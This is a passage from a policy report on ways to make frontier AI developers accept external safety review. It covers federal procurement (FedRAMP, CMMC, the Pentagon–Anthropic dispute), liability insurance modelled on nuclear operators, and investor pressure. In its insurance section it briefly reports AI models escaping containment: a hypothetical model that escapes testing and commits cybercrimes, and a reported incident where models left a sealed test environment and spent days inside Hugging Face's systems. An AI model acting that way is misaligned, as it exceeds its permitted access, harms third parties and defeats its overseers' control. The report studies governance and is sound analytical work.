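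Since 2025, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget has required agencies to run internal checks on "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before using them, and agency staff who did not develop the system must review the assessment of its effects. Agencies buying language models must also request documents such as the model's system card. A developer can meet that request with documents it already publishes.

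The Pentagon went further with Claude, Anthropic's main model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it for operational use. They gave the model tasks resembling real work and compared its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests.

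The testing of Claude for military use came close to routine review. Testers examined every new version, the developer did not choose the scope, and the military would not use an untested version. But nobody published the results, and the testers were assessing whether Claude suited the military's work, a narrower question than whether it was safe for everyone else.

No government appears to have made an independent safety review a general condition for buying a frontier model. The EU's rules apply to models on its market whether or not a government buys them, and CAISI's testing agreements are separate from purchasing.

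### FedRAMP and outside assessment of cloud services

The best-established US precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which since 2011 has set security rules for cloud services sold to federal agencies. The provider hires an accredited assessor to test the service against a government list of security controls. Officials read the assessor's report and decide whether to authorise the service. After authorisation, the provider must keep scanning for weaknesses and pay for a new assessment each year.

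Like AI developers, the provider chooses and pays its assessor, so it has the same reason to prefer a lenient one. FedRAMP limits this problem by accrediting assessors and having officials check their work. It also makes assessment more valuable to the provider by letting other agencies reuse the first agency's authorisation. An AI developer would likewise prefer one review that opened the whole federal market to a separate review for each agency.

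The process has often been slow and expensive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that providers' and agencies' costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. GSA said in 2025 that a backlog had kept some services waiting more than a year for final approval, and that it had cut the wait to about five weeks. That August it began prioritising popular AI assistants, partly because the government was keen to have them.

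Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025, which showed that the service could protect sensitive government data. FedRAMP assessors do not test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into other computers.

### CMMC and the limits of self-attestation

The Defense Department tried to move the defense industry from self-attestation to outside assessment. Contractors had promised for years to protect sensitive unclassified information by following 110 security requirements, and the department mostly accepted those promises without checking. In 2019 its inspector general visited contractors and found that they did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

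In a later case, the contractor MORSECORP assessed its own security in 2021 and reported a score of 104, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant it had hired told it the following year that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until 2023, after investigators had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

The department launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to replace such promises with evidence. After a long redesign, the first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase would have made outside assessment compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). A certificate would last three years. The department estimated that assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000 per cycle, on top of the cost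 of meeting the requirements.

Few companies were ready for the deadline. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* gives the count about six months beforehand, and PreVeil puts it at roughly 1,600 in June 2026. PreVeil also quotes Matt Travis, head of the programme's accreditation body, as saying that some of the 105 authorised assessment firms had no openings until the end of the year.

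It is hard to tell whether there were too few CMMC assessors. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports 125 certifications in February against a capacity of 1,496, and attributes the gap mostly to contractors who were not ready for assessment. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* describes the shortage as practically a non-issue and predicts 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the government's forecast. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so their figures deserve some caution.

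Both problems seem to have been real. Assessors had idle time in February, and at that month's pace, certifying the remaining 75,000 companies would take 50 years. But there were also far too few assessors for the programme the department had designed. Even at full capacity, they would need just over four years, and the first certificates would expire after three.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) adds that government research had suggested the rule would drive many companies out of defence work when the military urgently needed their innovations. It also cites an estimate that compliance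 would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

Contractors must still meet the security requirements and assess themselves. A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms, and by late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the DoD's chief information officer still lists the CMMC programme as paused in its first phase.

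The suspension penalised the companies that had taken the deadline seriously, because they had paid for certificates that their competitors no longer needed. Next time, they may wait to see whether the government will enforce the deadline. AI developers would have the same doubt about a purchasing condition for external review if officials postponed it once.

Reviewing a frontier AI model would be far more difficult than a CMMC assessment, but only a handful of companies build such models, so a queue of 75,000 is not a danger. The greater danger is dependence on particular suppliers, because the Pentagon can replace most small parts makers more easily than it can replace one of the few developers with a leading model.

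### Money, clearance and prestige

Direct government contracts are small relative to frontier developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. The table compares the full ceiling with one year of revenue, so it shows the largest share of that revenue the contracts could represent. The revenue figures are rounded from the companies' own statements.

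| Company | Contract ceiling | Annual revenue | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200m | $14bn (annualised, February 2026) | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | $200m | $20bn (annualised, end of 2025) | 1.0% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $200m | $400bn (2025) | 0.05% |

Spread over two years, Anthropic's contract comes to about 0.7% of its revenue. These shares would be smaller today because the companies have grown.

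At an invented profit margin of 40%, a developer would earn $80 million from the $200 million contract. That would cover two of the $35 million reviews in the earlier example, which run alongside development, but not one $105 million review that holds up a release. The contract could therefore be enough to win consent to an annual review timed to run alongside development, but not to one that delays a release for long.

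Developers have also sold to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and OpenAI made federal agencies a similar offer. Companies that charge $1 must want something other than immediate revenue, such as users who may pay full price later, influence over how officials use AI, or a reputation as a trusted supplier.

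Security clearance is probably worth more than most individual contracts. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance for Top Secret work. A competitor without clearance cannot take over that work quickly, however good its model is. If the government made clearance depend on regular safety review, a developer that refused review would risk losing its clearance and every later contract that required it.

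Government approval also influences other buyers. Defence contractors need tools that they can use on military projects, and private customers may treat federal approval as assurance. Anthropic says that losing the Pentagon's approval in 2026 cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the loss was at least ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic was trying to persuade a court that it had suffered harm, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the contract's value.

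### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

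On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and it set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

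The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. It feared that an overly restricted model might fail during a mission, and that Anthropic could change how later versions behaved. It also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

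Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. It told the court that its limits on use existed only in the contract, because it could not see how the military used Claude and could not alter or switch off a model the department had already installed. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

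The courts split. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the older law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. One reason was that officials' conduct did not match their stated fear. They had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On the day Anthropic received the designation, a senior official also told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

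On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority read the newer law to cover anyone who might, even with good intentions, manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. It accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms.

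The two decisions can both stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

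A government that can make safety review a condition of sale can also demand that a supplier remove its own safety limits. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Although the dispute was not about external review, it could make developers less willing to tell the military what their models cannot do safely, or to let a reviewer put it in writing, if they expect the buyer to treat the warning as defiance.

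Anthropic relied on its own testing when it said that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon suspected that the company's values were the real reason. An independent reviewer trusted by both sides could have helped them by testing Anthropic's claim, but could not have settled who should decide about surveillance, which is a political question.

### Why an urgent buyer is a weak enforcer

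A buyer enforces a condition mainly by threatening to stop buying, and the threat is weak if the buyer needs the product more than the seller needs the sale. Suppose a model is worth $2 million a day more to an agency than the next best option and would take 180 days to replace, so that suspending it would cost the agency $360 million. If the missing safety review would prevent only $100 million of expected harm, the agency has a good reason to continue without the review. If a second approved supplier could be ready in 20 days, suspension would cost only $40 million, and the agency would have a good reason to insist on the review. These figures are invented, except for the 180 days, which is the limit the Pentagon set for removing Claude.

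Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's products even after the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk. The National Security Agency began using Mythos in April 2026, according to news reports that Lin cites. An agency that wants a company's products despite such a label is unlikely to turn down a new model because an auditor's report is late.

The Pentagon cut off Anthropic, whose technology Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", and accepted the loss because it cared a great deal about the term Anthropic had refused. But officials suspended the CMMC rule when they feared losing suppliers, even though it protected the military's own information. A safety review of a frontier model would be even harder to enforce, because the agency alone would bear the disruption while much of the benefit would go to people outside it.

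Smaller penalties would be easier to enforce. An agency could withhold a tenth of each payment until the developer delivered its review, which would cost the developer money without depriving officials of the model. The agency could also keep two reviewed suppliers under contract, or let an office that does not use the product decide on waivers.

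## Insurers' requirements and the example of US nuclear operators

A liability insurer has a financial incentive to find out how careful its customer is, because it has promised to pay on the customer's behalf, whereas an agency that waives a review condition rarely has to compensate the people a faulty model injures. Insurers in other industries have acted on this incentive. Fire underwriters founded the body that writes US fire codes, and car insurers paid for the research institute whose crash-test ratings influenced vehicle design. But the leading AI developers can buy only a fraction of the cover they might need, which leaves insurers with little influence over them. US nuclear operators faced a comparable problem after 1979 and dealt with it by insuring and inspecting one another.

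### How an insurer can require review

Before selling a policy, an insurer can inspect the applicant or ask for an outside assessor's report, then set the premium according to the findings. While the policy runs, the insurer can require the customer to keep certain safeguards, report changes and let inspectors return. It can refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke those terms.

These conditions bind only customers that need the policy. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report whose sponsor, Fathom, also sponsored SB 813. Denying insurance worked because the ports required it, but no regulator or customer currently stops a frontier developer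 from releasing a model without insurance.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because they have less to lose from an accident if someone else will pay for it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only where companies were already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts to correct them outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up but did the research without its funding.

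Trout expects insurers to make little difference to accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can already punish the company by leaving. Insurers could do more about rare disasters that hurt strangers. One of Trout's examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged a milder version, in which models got out of a sealed test environment and spent most of four days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not threaten to leave.

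### How an audit can lower the premium

In simplified form, an insurer charges

**premium = expected loss + loading for uncertainty**

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The loading is an extra charge in case the insurer has misjudged that chance. For a policy that pays either in full or not at all, the two add up to P = L × (p + k × u), where L is the payout, p is the insurer's best estimate of the yearly chance of a claim, u is how far the true chance might plausibly be above or below that estimate, and k measures the insurer's caution. A real premium also includes expenses and profit.

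The table applies the formula to a policy that pays $50 million, with k set at 1. All the figures are invented.

| What the insurer knows | Plausible chance of a claim | Expected loss | Loading | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.2% to 1.4% | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| An audit confirms the best estimate | 0.6% to 1.0% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| An audit finds a worse risk | 1.0% to 1.4% | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
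| The company then repairs the fault | 0.2% to 0.6% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

In the second row the company is no safer, but its premium falls by $200,000 because the insurer's estimate is less likely to be wrong. In the third row the audit reveals a larger expected loss, but the premium stays the same because the loading shrinks by the same amount. A company can therefore have less to fear from an audit for its insurer than from one that could be used in court, where an adverse finding raises its liability.

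A company that privately puts its chance of a claim at 1.4% would still avoid the audit, because an audit would raise its premium to $800,000. If insurers find that companies that refuse audits have more accidents, they will charge every unaudited company more. The safer ones will then agree to an audit to avoid the higher premium, even if no law requires it.

The savings are modest, however. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even an audit of a frontier developer at the lowest assurance level would cost more than the $200,000 the company saves in the second row. A cheaper audit of a single product could pay for itself.

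### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most US businesses carry general liability insurance, and many of their policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since 1 January 2026, an optional ISO clause has let insurers exclude harm from generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. AIG secured permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest versions, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because an injured person's lawyer mentioned AI. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

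Insurers have withdrawn mainly because they cannot price the risk. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. The largest possible loss is too big, because one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. The average loss is unknown, since past cases range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's false advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also know far less than their customers do about how those customers use AI, and this is the problem that external review could do the most to reduce.

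Some experts think the alarm is overdone. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies that nobody designed for them. Insurance gives a company a reason to accept review only when the policy expressly covers AI. Insurers priced these older policies without asking about AI, and an exclusion leaves the company with no cover to protect.

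There is a small market for such policies. Their limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and their annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about how they govern AI.

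### AIUC-1 and Armilla's evaluations

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, has tied insurance to outside review most closely. Fortune (2025) reports that one of AIUC's founders was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR. AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas such as security, reliability and data handling. A company must be certified against the standard to get AIUC's insurance, which pays up to $50 million, and third parties re-evaluate its agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026.

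Under this arrangement, the company does not choose the schedule or the standard, and it loses its insurance if it refuses. AIUC would benefit from a lenient standard because it would have more customers to certify and insure. But whoever carries the policies loses money if unsafe agents pass, and so has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks.

Armilla, which began by testing AI systems, sells policies of up to $25 million with backing from two insurers at Lloyd's of London. It evaluates a customer's model before offering cover, and the measured performance can then serve as the baseline for a claim. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly in the evaluation and later managed only 85%, the customer could claim for the resulting losses. The policies also cover some regulatory violations. This kind of baseline suits faults that show up in ordinary use, but it would reveal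 little about whether a model might help someone build a weapon, because a model that does its normal work well can still be dangerous in that way.

These insurers mostly deal with companies that use AI or build products on other companies' models. Such companies often have to show business clients proof of insurance, which gives them a reason to accept the insurers' questions. But a firm that sells a customer-service agent built on Claude could pass a review without anyone examining Anthropic, Claude's developer.

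Insurers could still put indirect pressure on developers by charging less to companies that use reviewed models. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 businesses each paid $20,000 a year for AI cover and received a 10% discount, together they would save $20 million a year, and the developer could gain some of that money through higher prices or extra sales. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could use existing powers to encourage discounts for verified systems. Insurers would need to see the reviewer's results, which is another argument for publishing them.

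### How the leading developers insure themselves

OpenAI reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. This is less than six days of the revenue OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. At the rates in the premium example, the policy would cost $4.2 million a year, and an audit that confirmed the insurer's best estimate would save $1.2 million. That saving might pay for a small audit, but not for the $35 million review in the earlier example.

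When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover the full $1.5 billion settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

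Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Developers do promise to defend customers against some copyright claims. But these contracts cannot limit what a developer owes to third parties such as Hugging Face, so accidents that hurt third parties remain the largest gap in developers' protection.

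Google, Microsoft and Meta have insured some of their technology risks through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea. A captive can help a company save for a year of heavy losses, and it may buy further cover from outside insurers. But it is nearly useless as a check on safety, because the parent company controls it and can overrule any demand for an inspection. Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through such a captive. Developers could instead insure one another, as nuclear operators do.

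### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost a nearly new reactor, and the accident damaged public trust in every other nuclear operator. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

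About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. They watch operators at work, inspect equipment, read maintenance records and interview staff at all levels. INPO's standards go beyond the legal minimum. Some team members are INPO staff. Others are on loan from rival plants, which keeps the team's knowledge current and lets the visitors take good ideas back to their own plants.

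INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't make the ratings public, but it shows them to the operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant has a poor rating has to face the others, who know that an accident there could harm their own companies. The rating is also easy to understand for a chief executive who has never worked at a reactor and might not follow a long technical report.

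Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon left. The company seems to have taken INPO's warnings seriously only once the shutdown was costing it money every day.

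### The insurers behind INPO

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, insures only members of INPO, and INPO's ratings influence the premiums it charges. NEIL covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity during a long shutdown, which had severely strained the finances of Three Mile Island's owner. After a very large loss, NEIL can bill all its policyholders for more money.

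The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site. INPO has no legal power of its own, but an operator that left it would lose its usual insurer and would have to find another one willing to cover a plant that its peers no longer inspected, or stop running the plant.

A second body, American Nuclear Insurers, covers operators' liability to the public and inspects plants as well. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can see INPO's reports, so a plant that hid a fault to get a good evaluation from INPO would still risk the NRC finding it.

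INPO's inspections meet three of the four criteria for routine review. They recur on a schedule, INPO decides what to examine, and operators that refuse face serious consequences. They don't meet the fourth criterion, publication, although fellow operators and NEIL see the ratings and can act on them.

### Evidence on nuclear safety

US plants have become much safer since INPO began. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten and gives insurers much of the credit. Plants have also gone from producing less than 60% of the electricity they could generate at full power year-round in 1980 to around 90% since the early 2000s.

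It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Later, larger companies bought many plants and ran them more efficiently, and some poorly performing plants closed. Because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare its members with similar plants outside it.

INPO has missed serious faults too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's thick steel lid in one spot. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visiting reviewers nor the NRC's permanent inspectors had caught it.

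The insurers' record on pricing is easier to check. Trout reports that in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study estimated one in every 20,000. With the roughly 70 reactors operating in 1979, the insurers' figure implied a serious incident about every six years and the government's about every 290. The insurers were closer, although they had very little data. This suggests that insurers can price AI disasters without a long history of losses, but reactors changed much more slowly than frontier models do.

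### Why operators accepted inspection by their peers

Nuclear operators share one another's losses by law as well as through NEIL. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits operators' liability for accidents, private insurance now pays the first $500 million or so of claims from the public. If claims exceed that, every operator must pay up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns, wherever the accident happened. Even operators of well-run plants therefore have a financial reason to want badly run plants inspected. They also stand to lose if an accident elsewhere leads the NRC to impose stricter rules on all operators.

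In 1979 the operators had little reason to fear helping a competitor. Most were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by showing one in Illinois how to maintain a pump. Some plants began to compete in electricity markets in the 1990s, and INPO survived. This suggests the lack of competition mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going.

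Safety was also profitable more often for nuclear operators than it is for AI developers. A nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut for repairs, so many of the faults INPO found were already costing the owner money, whereas an AI model with a dangerous fault can keep earning until something goes wrong.

Frontier developers share some of the operators' worries. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt the whole industry, but that each company would rather let the others pay for preventing it. But the developers compete for the same customers and engineers, so a modest accident at one company might send business to another. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's models would also learn things that OpenAI could use. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need permanent staff or outside experts instead of engineers on loan from other developers, and would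 lose some of the current knowledge that peers bring.

Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would charge each member according to its risk, fund safety research and monitor members closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC with insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, also lists a developers' mutual as one possible way to cover catastrophes. Trout thinks the government could encourage one simply by signalling that it would not object, since federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though not from the ban on boycotts.

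An AI insurer's independence would be harder to preserve than a nuclear insurer's. NEIL can risk offending one operator because it insures many others. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord formed a mutual, each might supply about a sixth of its income, and any of them could threaten to leave and set up a captive insurer. They could carry out that threat because no US regulator requires AI developers to carry insurance, whereas the NRC requires it of nuclear operators.

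### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for what AI insurers are doing now. It began in the late 1990s with small, narrow policies. Insurers then excluded computer-related losses from ordinary policies, and a separate market developed to cover them. It took about 20 years to mature.

Cyber insurance was profitable but did little to improve security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. An insurer that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that required only a questionnaire.

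Some insurers made it harder for customers to learn from attacks. After a breach, they sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from a claim but left the customer more exposed to later attacks. Laws that required companies to disclose breaches reduced the problem because companies then had less to hide.

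Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they agree on a few basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that insurers can restrain AI companies even if they cannot judge each company's precautions, because premiums based on size would make rapid expansion more expensive. Even if so, a premium based only on size gives a developer no reason to accept a review, since the review's result would not change the premium.

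### Compulsory insurance and a federal backstop

If developers can do without insurance, a government could require it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers carry insurance for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not it had been careless, so a presumption of reasonable care would not help it. A review would then matter only for its effect on safety and the premium, and the developer would gain less from hiding evidence of negligence.

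There is some evidence that requiring insurance can work. Studies of environmental damage find that companies take less care when they are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, and Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling found that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. But AI insurers could not currently sell enough coverage for a catastrophe, so most proposals add a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay losses above a certain level.

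The Price-Anderson Act is the usual template. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, so the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of that promise with payments shared among the operators, which together with private insurance now provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that sum, and the law commits Congress only to consider what further compensation is needed. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, a cap on liability does not reduce the harm an accident could do.

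The AIUC report, as described by CSIS, sketches an AI version of the nuclear operators' insurance scheme. It might start with $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only for losses above both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but not activate it until there is enough data on losses to set its limits.

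A hypothetical example shows how a backstop can make a developer less cautious. A developer with $10 billion of assets faces a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion of damage. A review and repair programme would halve that chance and cost the developer $30 million a year. Insurance premiums match the risk exactly, and the developer is liable for all the damage unless someone else has agreed to pay.

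| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from the review | Does the saving exceed $30m? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance; the developer can lose only its assets | $5m | No |
| $20bn of compulsory insurance and no backstop | $15m | No |
| $20bn of compulsory insurance and a free backstop | $10m | No |
| $20bn of compulsory insurance and a backstop that charges for the risk | $50m | Yes |

Compulsory insurance triples the developer's incentive to accept the review. The free backstop reduces that incentive by a third, because the developer's own assets are no longer at stake. But the backstop helps the victims, who would receive the full $100 billion instead of $30 billion. Charging the developer for the backstop keeps that benefit and makes the review worthwhile.

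The US backstop for terrorism insurance, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, charges insurers nothing in advance. The AIUC report warns that the backstop works as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. To charge for an AI backstop, the government would need a credible estimate of each developer's risk, and it could refuse to cover a developer that would not let reviewers produce one.

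Defining the event that triggers payment may be the hardest part. A reactor accident happens at a known place, but a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies, some of which made the damage worse themselves. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug maker Merck spent years in court over whether its insurers could treat the attack as an act of war and refuse to pay about $1.4 billion, and the case was settled only in January 2024. A narrow insurance requirement, limited to a few developers and to disasters that their own models cause directly, would leave less to dispute. Trout favours a narrow requirement partly because a broad one would spread insurers' attention over many small, routine claims and leave little for the rare disasters that customers and ordinary competition do least to prevent.

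## Investor pressure

Investors lose money when a developer has an accident, as insurers do, but they also gain when its model sells well. They therefore have a reason to want safety problems found and another to want the next model released quickly. They could press for external review in four ways.

| Channel | Who acts | What they can demand | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding | Venture funds and large corporate partners | A review before they pay, or access to reviewers' reports | Losing the money or accepting a lower price |
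| Listing rules | A stock exchange | A review before listing and every year afterwards | Losing access to public investors |
| Shareholder proposals | Shareholders, including small ones | A vote asking the board for a report or a policy | Embarrassment, and opposition to directors |
| Lawsuits | Shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Damages, fines and changes to how the board works | The payment and the release of internal documents |

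### Terms of private funding

Investors have the most power just before they hand over the money. Funding terms are usually confidential, so a safety condition could exist without the public knowing. The best-known conditions concern money and control. In 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company changing its corporate structure by the end of the year.

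Microsoft obtained a form of outside verification from OpenAI. Some of its contractual rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so. Microsoft had a great deal to lose if OpenAI made the announcement too early, whereas an investor rarely has so much money at stake in whether a particular model is safe.

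Developers can also turn down investors whose terms they dislike. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, about $10 billion less than the total it had raised. Its investors may regain some power, because it has promised to spend $637 billion on computing, nearly five times what it held.

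Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more influence over Anthropic than most investors, because nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. But they also sell it computing power and collect fees on its sales, as Fried notes, so a delayed release costs them money too.

### Anthropic's prospectus

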